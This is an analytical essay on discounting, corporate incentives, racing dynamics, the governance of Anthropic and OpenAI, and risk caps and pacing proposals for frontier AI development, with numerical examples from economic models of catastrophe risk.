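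Later directors also have no reason to care about the starting date. Someone who joined the board in year 10 and discounted at 20% would have 11% of the say because of when other people adopted the rule. The calendar-date weights for benefits and risks have the same weakness. Millner and Heal accept a version of this point for a country in which each generation decides how much oil to extract. They expect each generation to apply its own views afresh, since earlier generations have no voice. A board whose members come and go is more like that country than like the twins.

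*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) shows that shifting weights of this kind can arise from efficient sharing, without anyone imposing them. But the shift continues indefinitely, and in the long run almost all the influence goes to the most patient member, even if that member's discount rate is only slightly lower than the others'.

### Delegates, binding rules and vetoes

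The simplest remedy is to let one person decide. A delegate with a constant rate is consistent and never overrules a unanimous board. The board can choose the delegate by voting on the members' discount rates, or on each member's favourite plan, instead of on every possible plan. Pakhnin explains that these restricted votes have a stable winner, the member with the median rate. But the other members' views then stop counting. In the example, the middle director would release every system at once, however strongly the patient director objected. Delegation also brings consistency only if the board cannot dismiss the delegate when the launch approaches.

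A compromise rate takes everyone's views into account but sometimes overrides a preference that all members share. Pakhnin describes an argument by Feng and Ke that this can be reasonable when later generations are affected. They would require the group to follow a unanimous preference only if every later generation shares it. Under that condition, any constant rate below that of the most impatient member is acceptable in their model. For example, both directors like Plan B today, but a board with the same views that took office in five years would face a loss of 13 and a later gain of 10, and all of its members would object.

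A binding rule lets a group make a plan together and then prevents its members from undoing it. *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts* (Millner and Heal, 2014) compares an efficient plan with a vote in a model of a group that owns a growing asset. If the group can bind itself, the efficient plan is better for every member. If it cannot, later decisions undercut the plan, and the group may do better to fix each member's share of income and vote on how much to consume in total. When Millner and Heal gave the members the rates of pure time preference that economists recommended in a survey, voting did better under a wide range of assumptions.

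The model divides consumption among the members, so it is of little use for analysing risks that everyone shares. Its conclusion about commitment still applies, because an excellent plan does little good if the board will abandon it. A binding rule can prevent this, but it may also stop the board from acting on new evidence. A rule that delays a system's release should therefore state in advance which findings would permit an earlier one.

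Requiring a supermajority does not rule out cycles, because Jackson and Yariv extend their result to supermajority rules. A requirement of unanimity does rule them out, since a plan can replace another only if every member prefers it, but it favours whatever the board has already decided. This can help if the board has adopted a plan to hold, because the patient director can then block the reversal in year 10. A consistent member who had good reason to support the plan will keep defending it unless they learn something that changes their mind or leave the board.

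Pakhnin describes a related proposal by Chambers and Echenique, in which the group gives each plan the lowest value that any member gives it. If never releasing the system counts as zero, the group releases it only if every member gives release a positive value. In effect, each member has a veto, and the vetoes are consistent because each member's own preferences are consistent.

A board that holds an AI system now can still release it next year, but once it releases the system it may be unable to take it back. If a simple majority is enough for release, supporters of release need to win only once, while supporters of holding must win every time. Requiring more than a simple majority for release corrects this imbalance, but it also allows one very cautious member to keep a safe and useful system from the public indefinitely.

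### Disagreement about time and disagreement about danger

Directors who argue about a release may share a discount rate but disagree about the facts. Millner and Heal note that stated opinions about discount rates often mix values with forecasts. A disagreement about values can look the same as one about facts, even when they need to be handled differently.

Suppose neither director has any pure time preference, but one puts the yearly extinction hazard at 1% and the other at 20%. Their weights on later outcomes are the same as in the first table. If they treat both estimates as equally likely, they will again release a system that is ready today and plan to hold one that will be ready in ten years.

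This time they have a reason to keep to the plan. Survival is evidence of a low hazard, as in the earlier example with Stern's figure, so after ten years the credence in the higher estimate should have fallen from 50% to 11%. Millner and Heal's rule requires exactly this shift in influence, but here it follows from evidence, so a director who joins in year 10 has as much reason to accept it as anyone else. Evidence cannot settle a disagreement about ρ in this way.

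Disagreement about probabilities can cause a separate problem. Jackson and Yariv mention a theorem by Mongin showing that a group cannot in general merge its members' probabilities into a single shared one. But if the members agree on how good or bad each outcome would be, they can average their probabilities without overruling a unanimous preference.

A board should therefore ask its members for their discount rates and their risk estimates separately, before anyone votes. In the example of the developer that can hold its system for a year, with a catastrophe fifty years away, one director has a ρ of 5% and thinks the delay would cut the risk by half a percentage point, which is below the 1.2 points needed to justify holding at that rate. Another has a ρ of 1% and thinks the delay would cut the risk by only 0.02 points, which is below the 0.03 points needed. Both vote to release. If tests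 showed that the delay would cut the risk by half a point, the director with the lower rate would switch to holding, and the other would have no reason to.

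## Why a company may act less patiently than its members

An AI company could act impatiently even if every director, employee and shareholder gave later wellbeing full weight. It has to earn a return on its investors' money, it would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe, and it may expect a rival to take whatever it gives up by waiting. These pressures don't come from pure time preference, so they remain even if the board avoids the inconsistency that arises when members discount at different rates.

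### The cost of capital

A company's cost of capital is the average return that its lenders and shareholders require. Companies commonly use it as their discount rate. If a company can earn 7% a year on its money, it will pay at most $5.1 million today to avoid a $10 million bill in ten years, because investing that sum would cover the bill.

*The Externality of Discounted Externalities* (Greenfield and Partnoy, 2025) argues that companies therefore undervalue future harm even when the law makes them pay for all of it. Its main example is Boeing, which had two 737 MAX aircraft crash, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Suppose that ten years earlier Boeing had foreseen the crashes and expected to pay $10 million for each death. At a discount rate of 7%, it would have spent up to about $1.7 billion to prevent them. At a social discount rate of 1%, preventing the same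 deaths would justify spending $3.1 billion.

The gap widens with time. A $10 million loss in fifty years counts as over $6 million today at a 1% discount rate, but less than $340,000 at 7%. Young companies discount even more steeply because investors expect many of them to fail. At 30%, a rate that Greenfield and Partnoy give for some start-ups, a $10 million court judgment in five years counts as only $2.7 million today.

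One remedy is to increase the damages. Greenfield and Partnoy calculate that a company discounting at 7% would have to expect a judgment of $17 million in ten years to take a life valued at $10 million as seriously as society does. For a death in fifty years, the same method gives a judgment of about $179 million. They also suggest that governments could subsidise precautions, or that boards could adopt a low discount rate for decisions that put lives at risk.

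The argument is weaker if companies choose their discount rates carefully. Investors demand a high return because profits are uncertain, which is a poor reason to discount a bill that the company is almost sure to receive. But a company that applies one rate to everything will make the mistake that Greenfield and Partnoy describe.

Suppose the developer in our earlier example had to pay for every loss in full as it occurred and earned exactly what users gained. Waiting a year would still cut the risk by half a percentage point. At a discount rate of 7%, the developer would wait if the catastrophe would come within about 18 years. At 30%, it would release the system without waiting even if the catastrophe would be immediate, because a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by at least 0.6 points.

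### Losses the company never pays

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a company can pay only what it has. If a company could not fully compensate the people it might harm, it has too little reason to be careful. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether AI companies would be unable to pay damages of about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could now pay that much. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its sale of shares in November 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion.

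A disaster could do far more damage than a company could pay for. If an AI system killed a million people, the damage would be $10 trillion at $10 million a life, and a company worth $1.4 trillion could pay at most 14% of it. Suppose a launch has a 1% chance of causing this disaster. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $14 billion, so a launch that earned them $20 billion would look profitable to them. Raising the legal damages would not deter the owners, because they already stand to lose everything they have in the company.

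Extinction would leave nobody to sue. The owners' financial loss would be the same as in a bankruptcy, however many people died.

A company's owners and staff would also die if its AI caused human extinction, and most of them care about other people, but this may not stop them from taking the risk. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains that someone who strongly opposes human extinction can still gain from risking it if the system benefits them, the catastrophe is uncertain or distant, and they do not value humanity's survival vastly more than their other interests.

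In one of its examples, a person must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built, which they think has a 1% chance of being an existential threat. They value humanity's future less than ten times as much as their career. Avoiding a 1% risk to that future is therefore worth less than a tenth of their career to them, so they deploy the model if cancelling it would damage their career by more than that. Someone who would lose their whole career by cancelling would do so only if they valued humanity's future at least 100 times as much as their career.

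AI Impacts wrote that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decision. If it could come within a few years, people inside the company have more to lose. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 by Jones's figures. That risk is a deterrent, but it would not stop someone whose shares would gain $1 million from the launch, unless they also cared a good deal about other people.

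The temptation grows if someone else would probably take the same risk anyway. If there is an 80% chance that another team would deploy an equally dangerous model in its place, cancelling the project lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, and the person would have to value humanity's future at 500 careers to justify cancelling. This reasoning holds only if the second project would replace the first. If both teams deploy models that each carry an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 1.99%, and one team holding back lowers it by 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as if it were the only team.

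### When a company in a race stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which only the most advanced technology creates danger. Two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and in the basic model stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, there is a yearly hazard, h, of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning their current profits.

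Let a be the proportional rise in a firm's yearly profit from advancing for another year while its rival's technology stays the same. The firm is willing to stop when:

a ≤ h

The discount rate, r, does not affect the firm's choice of when to stop. A firm that has stopped advancing and earns a profit of π every year is worth π/r. If it advances for one more month, all its later profits rise by a fraction a/12, which is worth (a/12) × π/r. It also takes an h/12 chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of (h/12) × π/r. Both amounts contain π/r, so it cancels, much as the discount rate cancelled in Jones's model of how long to run a dangerous AI. A more patient firm values future profits more, but this raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

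Rivalry raises *a*, because a more advanced firm also takes customers from its competitor. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year, and a firm's market grows by 30% a year as its technology improves, so *a* is 30%. If the firms always split the market equally, they stop after one year, with a 22% chance of a disaster by then. If a more advanced firm wins a larger share, *a* rises to 80%, and both firms continue for about three and a half years, with a 78% chance of a disaster. The figures are only illustrative, but competition for market share causes the entire increase in risk.

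The discount rate returns if the technology stays dangerous after the firms stop. Let h′ be the rise in the yearly hazard from advancing for another year. A firm then stops when:

a ≤ h′/(r + h)

Suppose h is 5% and h′ is 2 percentage points. At a discount rate r of 5%, a firm stops once another year would raise its profit by less than 20%. At 15%, it continues until the gain falls below 10%. A high cost of capital therefore prolongs the race if AI systems remain dangerous for as long as they are in use. Raising h to 15% while keeping r at 5% has the same effect, because a firm that already expects a disaster has less to lose.

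### Slow detection and distrust

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither continues past the point where a equals h, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is slow, a firm can be less sure of this. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime.

In this example, both firms should already stop. Advancing for a year raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 15%, the hazard is 25% a year, and both firms discount at 10%. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the following values.

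| What happens | Value to a firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The firm stops, and its rival notices after a year on average and stops | 7.3 |
| Both firms race until the disaster | 3.3 |
| The firm stops, but its rival never does | 2 |

With an average delay of one year, stopping first is much better than racing to the end. With a delay of more than ten years, it is worse, so each firm can reasonably keep racing because it expects the other to do so. Writing c for the yearly damage that a rival's progress does to a firm's profit, the longest average delay at which stopping first still pays is:

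(h − a + c)/(r × a)

At a discount rate of 30%, this limit falls from 10 years to 3.3. Impatient firms need faster detection because the reward for stopping first comes only after the rival has responded. Even when detection is fast enough, each firm would rather be the second to stop, so both firms may overshoot for a while.

Distrust can do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be unwilling ever to stop. With a one-year detection delay, stopping first is worth 7.3 if the rival follows and 2 if it does not, compared with 3.3 for racing. A firm should therefore stop first only if it thinks its rival is at least 25% likely to follow. Below 25%, both firms in the model race until disaster strikes, even if both would have been willing to stop. Above 25%, two willing firms may still race until disaster, but this becomes less likely as trust grows. If each thinks the other is 50%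 likely to follow, the probability is at most 11%.

When trust is low, detecting sooner that the other firm has stopped does not always help. A firm that stops first loses less, but so does a firm that keeps racing until it sees the other stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two distrustful firms could agree to stop on the same day if detection were slow, but with moderately faster detection each would be tempted to wait for proof that the other had stopped.

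### Pauses that companies can reverse

An AI company that pauses can start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this, along with safety research that advances at a steady rate. In the model, there is danger only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. The firms can race, or they can develop slowly enough that their technology never gets ahead of that research.

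Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm's technology, the hazard is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety research, and the effects on profit are the same as in the example above. At a hazard below 2.5% a year, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace, because either would gain by speeding up. Between 2.5% and 10%, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, a race at full speed is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing.

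The results are alarming because these firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. Two such firms would not slow down even if the hazard were 2% a year, twenty times Stern's figure for human extinction from all causes. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about other people's losses would find it easier to hold back.

The discount rate makes no difference in this example because the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises as technology gets further ahead of safety, patient firms are more likely to hold back, since they give more weight to the greater danger later in the race. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company can develop a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it, and so build a lead before its rival responds.

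### How much of the hurry comes from discounting

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to separate discounting from rivalry. In its main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. If they acted in their joint interest, they would take 69 months. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, compared with about 4% at the coordinated pace.

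At racing speed, each extra month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points, equal to the monthly discount rate, is enough to justify the delay. Each racing company counts only a third of the hazard its research adds, which raises this threshold to 0.75 points. The paper attributes the remaining gap between 0.75 and 8.3 points to competition for commercial leadership.

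That division depends on the discount rate, and the rate used, 0.25% a month or about 3% a year, is low for a company. At about 33% a year, discounting and the shared hazard would explain the entire 8.3 points without any contest. That is close to the rate Greenfield and Partnoy give for start-ups, but probably too high for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The paper also sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the assumed speed, so anything the other two causes don't explain is counted as rivalry. Its results are therefore good evidence that rivalry could produce this much haste, but weaker evidence that it does.

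### What the companies' leaders say they want

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "I would prefer that" and added that it would be better for the world, but he also said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin*.

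Their answers fit the case in which each firm prefers to stop if its rival stops, and impatience alone does not easily explain them. An impatient company would gain less from a joint pause and might not want one. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon supported the call.

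Statements like these are easy to make, however, because they commit a company to nothing until every rival agrees. A company that meant to keep racing could say the same. They may still help if they raise each company's estimate of the chance that the others would follow, which needs to reach only 25% in the example above.

### Who decides at Anthropic

A chief executive's wishes matter only if the people with power over the company share them or let the chief executive decide. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, describes an unusual division of power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

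| Group | Power | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | Large shareholdings, most of which they have pledged to give away |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of that vote | The share price |
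| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one | The share price and their contracts with Anthropic |

The trust comes closest to representing people in the distant future. Its trustees have no financial stake, and its power to elect directors has no end date. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists its four current members as a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, trustees serve one-year terms. Terms this short could make it harder for them to defend an unpopular delay.

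The co-founders' outlook is harder to classify. Their voting power comes from a single share with no economic rights, and they keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This weakens the link between their votes and their wealth, but they built the company and presumably want it to succeed. Their special vote ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the jointly owned company for 90 days. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing them and the employees together to overrule the trust until then.

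Public shareholders have the most direct interest in profit but very little formal power. Anthropic's S-1 filing warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. It also warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Investors can still influence the company because it needs their money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand before the share sale. Even with the $117 billion from the sale, more than $500 billion would have to come from future revenue, borrowing or new shares. A long delay in releasing a product would reduce revenue and probably the share price, which would make it harder to borrow or sell new shares. The trust can protect the directors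 from a shareholder vote, but they still have to consider how much it costs to raise money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, likewise expected the share sale to put growing pressure on the governance structure.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the company, which is a public benefit corporation. The foundation's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. In decisions about safety and security, the directors must consider only that mission and not shareholders' returns.

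Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation is also a major investor. It held about 26% of the company when the company reorganised, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation's mission gives it a reason to avoid a catastrophe, but also a reason to want commercial success, because it can spend more on its charitable work if the company's value rises. At first, most of the same people sat on both boards, which made the foundation less able to act as an independent check.

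Outside shareholders may soon play a larger role. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted its own filing for a share sale but had not decided on the timing.

### How promises to pause have changed

A company can sincerely promise to pause and later abandon that plan, like the choosers in the earlier examples. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened such promises, though the reasons they gave were mostly about rivals.

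In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that stopping alone while less careful developers continued could leave the world less safe. It also said that measuring dangerous capabilities was harder than it had expected, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October filing, where Anthropic treats slowing down as something the industry must do together.

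OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained high after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

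Rivalry is a coherent but limited reason for both changes, because its strength depends on which systems are dangerous. If only the most advanced system is dangerous, as in *Racing to Ruin*, a company that is behind adds no risk by continuing. But if every powerful system could cause its own catastrophe, a company that launches a dangerous system adds risk however reckless its rivals are.

The difficulty of measuring danger is a weaker reason to drop a pause, though it is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds for one. Better evidence that a model is safe would justify a shorter pause, but an inconclusive test does not change the expected risk.

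Neither company said that it had come to care less about the future, and a company would be unlikely to announce this if it had. Its later choices could provide better evidence. If rivalry is the only thing keeping a company from pausing, it should accept a pause that its competitors join and outsiders can verify, even if this delays its revenue. If it refused those terms without new evidence that its system was safe, rivalry would not explain the refusal. A more likely explanation would be its cost of capital or the fact that it would bear only part of the losses.

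## Limiting the risk directly instead of choosing a rate

A developer can also set a limit on the risk it may impose, rather than add up discounted gains and losses. Among the plans that stay within the limit, it picks the one that takes the least benefit away from users. The discount rate then no longer affects how safe the system must be.

Suppose launching a system today would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and each year of safety work lowers that risk by a fifth. Under a cap of 1%, the developer waits a little over seven years. It waits just as long if the catastrophe would come in 2080 instead of next year, or if its ρ is 5% instead of zero. To reduce what users lose from the delay, it has to reach 1% sooner. If extra funding let it cut the risk by two-fifths a year, the wait would fall to just over three years.

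### Why cap the risk

The moral argument for capping the risk is that nobody may expose people to grave danger so that others can gain. A factory may not give its neighbours a one-in-ten chance of death to make goods cheaper for its customers, however many customers it has. A discounted sum allows this if the customers gain enough, but a cap does not. A cap also protects people who would be harmed in 2080 as fully as people who would be harmed tomorrow. AI differs from the factory because most of the people at risk would also benefit. But those who benefit least would face the same danger as everyone else, and few of them have agreed to it.

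The economic argument for a cap is that people can agree on it without agreeing on a discount rate. The two directors who discounted at 1% and 20% could both accept a 1% limit on launch risk, each for their own reasons. A fixed limit also applies equally to a system that is ready today and one that will be ready in ten years, so the limit itself gives the board no reason to drop its plan when the launch date arrives. But the director who discounts at 20% may still want to repeal the cap on launch day, so the board would need to make it binding.

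### Two proposals for slowing AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by a group that forecasts AI progress, responded with four options for the United States:

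- **A pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research.
- **Older research models.** Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk cap.** Outside assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk, and the government limits it to, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

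The group thinks a well-run risk cap would be best, because it would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. It also acknowledges that assessors may be wrong, that companies will press them for low estimates, and that a government could use their judgements to punish a company it dislikes.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing AI progress, without halting training altogether, to give researchers more time to reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries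 would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

The AI Futures Project has since made one of its options more specific. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to adopt a more durable policy.

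### Every cap contains a trade-off

A developer that stops safety work once the risk falls to a cap has decided that reducing it further is not worth the delay. In the example with a 1% cap, an eighth year of safety work would cut the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. That cut justifies a year's delay at any discount rate below 10%, by the formula for a one-off loss with b/v at 0.02 and an immediate catastrophe. A developer that skips the eighth year is therefore acting as if it discounted wellbeing at 10% a year or more. The table gives the implied rates for tighter caps. Each rate includes any allowance for the extinction hazard.

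| Cap on launch risk | Wait, starting from 5% | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 years | 10% |
| 0.1% | 18 years | 1% |
| 0.01% | 28 years | 0.1% |

Someone who accepts the moral argument can fairly reply that the cap is based on what people owe one another, not on such a calculation. But the argument doesn't determine a number, and anyone choosing between 1% and 0.1% has to consider what people would lose from the extra ten years.

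A cap of zero does not avoid the problem. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that we can never reduce risks to precisely zero, and the same is true of aircraft and medicines, so a zero cap would forbid AI development, aircraft and medicines alike. It would also forbid leaving today's AI systems running, since they carry some risk too. If the cap covered every source of risk, even doing nothing would exceed it.

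The AI Futures Project admits that its example of 1% a month is "enormously high". American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the disaster would be far worse than a plane crash. The group chose the figure by estimating how much risk the United States could remove while staying ahead of China. It therefore reflects what seems achievable in a race rather than how much risk people may impose on one another.

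A cap can even permit more risk than a discounted sum. Jones's planner, with γ = 2 and AI-driven growth of 10% a year, would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%. A company at the limit of 1% a month would reach that total in five months. (The two catastrophes differ somewhat, since the group's cap also covers a permanent loss of human control that leaves survivors.)

### Operating a system and advancing it

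In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds these proposals into a model of a single developer and asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe and a deadline. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The deadline limits how many months late any level of capability may arrive, and it represents the lead over a rival.

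The developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research makes the models stronger, and stronger models speed up the research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces every later hazard. The monthly hazard is:

(operating danger + advancing danger × pace) × e^(−S)

Operating danger comes from having a model of a given capability in use, since each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Advancing danger comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Advancing danger depends on how far capability rises, so it is the same for ten steps forward whether they take one year or three. Taking three years adds two years of operating danger, so slowing down helps only if the developer learns enough in the extra time to outweigh the added danger.

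Gan uses the same full-speed scenario as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, with 18 months of development and a 75% chance of catastrophe. At full speed, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, because capability rises fastest then and stronger models are more dangerous.

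### Keeping the ceiling and the deadline

The ceiling in the scenario is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The deadline allows a year's delay, so development may take up to 30 months. Whether the developer can meet both depends on how fast safety research works:

- Without any safety knowledge, the final model's operating danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve it 5.8 times.
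- With all computing power in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months. The whole job takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30.
- If safety research were less than 57% as productive as this, the job would take more than 30 months, and no plan could keep both promises.

These figures are a minimum, because a developer also needs computing power to build the stronger models. In Gan's main plan, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for the first year, then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can match the original pace of capability research with an eighth of the total instead of half. Until month 30, the rest goes to safety research and customers get nothing.

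Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% on the scenario's full-speed path. Customers lose 13% of the value of their services when measured over five years, and all of it when measured over two.

A regulator with better evidence about safety research could choose a cheaper plan. The table compares three versions. In the third, safety research returns to its usual 5% share after the first year.

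| Plan | Safety productivity needed | Five-year loss | Two-year loss | Risk at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% to safety and 39% to customers | 100% | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |
| A year of safety research, then 5% to safety | 108% | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |

The last plan breaks the monthly ceiling at the assumed productivity, even though its total risk is only 9%. A plan can also stay under the ceiling and have a high total risk, because a monthly ceiling limits the total only loosely. A developer that stayed at 4.9% for all 30 months would comply and still have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's plans carry much less total risk only because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on the total risk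 over the whole period would protect people more directly.

If safety research is less productive than expected, a risk ceiling still limits the hazard but lengthens the delay. In one version of the rule, the delay rises from 12 months to 25 if research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive. Minimum shares of computing power instead fix the dates and let the risk rise. A regulator that promises both a risk ceiling and a deadline can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

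### The horizon as a hidden discount rate

The same plan reduces what customers get by 13% over five years but by 100% over two, because they get nothing for 30 months and full-speed service afterwards. The percentage therefore depends on how many of the later months Gan counts. The two-year and five-year figures in the next table are published, and the others are calculated from the same formulas.

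| Years counted | Share of service value lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

The model discounts services at 3% a year, but this has little effect. Computing power doubles every six months, and the value that customers get from it grows with its square root, so the value of services doubles every year once development is complete. With that growth, the total over an endless future is infinite at any ordinary discount rate, and a 30-month loss is 0% of it. Gan therefore has to stop counting at some point. This cut-off is a very abrupt form of discounting, because services just after it get no weight while those just before it keep most of theirs.

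Which plan is better for customers can depend on the time horizon. Gan's service losses ignore the chance that a catastrophe ends the service. If we include that chance, at the assumed productivity, customers of the safest plan can expect about 85% of the full-speed value over five years. Customers of a full-speed developer can expect at most 27%, because they have a 75% chance of losing most of that value. Over five years, the safest plan is therefore better for customers, even without counting the other harms of a catastrophe. Over two years, the safest plan gives them nothing, so full speed is better.

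A companion paper by Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, fixes what customers may lose and then minimises the risk. If customers give up about two months' worth of services and capability research continues at full speed, extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The regulator can also take computing power from capability research, but customers then wait longer for the finished system. They lose more from this delay when more of the freed computing power could serve them once development ends. If they would get more than about 64% of the total, they lose less when the regulator takes the computing power from their present services. Below that share, they lose less when it slows capability research.

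### How much rests on judgement

The scenario's 18 months, 75% risk and one-year lead are all illustrative figures from the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to make safe. Other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. In the companion paper, if the risk starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same sacrifice by customers lowers it to 14%.

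The productivity of safety research matters more, and nobody has measured it. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's guess that a risk cap would lower the danger from 75% to about 40%, treating the cap as equivalent to a year's pause. On that basis, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The estimate of 8% risk under the main plan depends on this guess and on the assumption that what researchers learn from early models protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models became more capable, the main plan would need safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

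Setting the deadline also requires judgement. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months, and that slowing down may reduce America's overall speed little or not at all. If that is right, a regulator could allow a longer delay, and safety research would not need to be as productive.

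### When slowing down raises the total risk

A cap that leads a developer to wait makes sense only if waiting is fairly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's objection to treating a standstill as safe therefore applies here too. They add that faster development shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous level, and conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, slowing down reduces both income and safety.

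Their result can fail if speed is dangerous. Suppose that doubling the pace halves the time spent on each advance but makes each month of advancing four times as dangerous. The total danger from advancing then doubles, and going slower may be safer. The result also concerns technology as a whole, whereas an AI regulator can choose which kind of research to slow. Moving computing power from capability research to safety research changes the direction of development as well as its speed.

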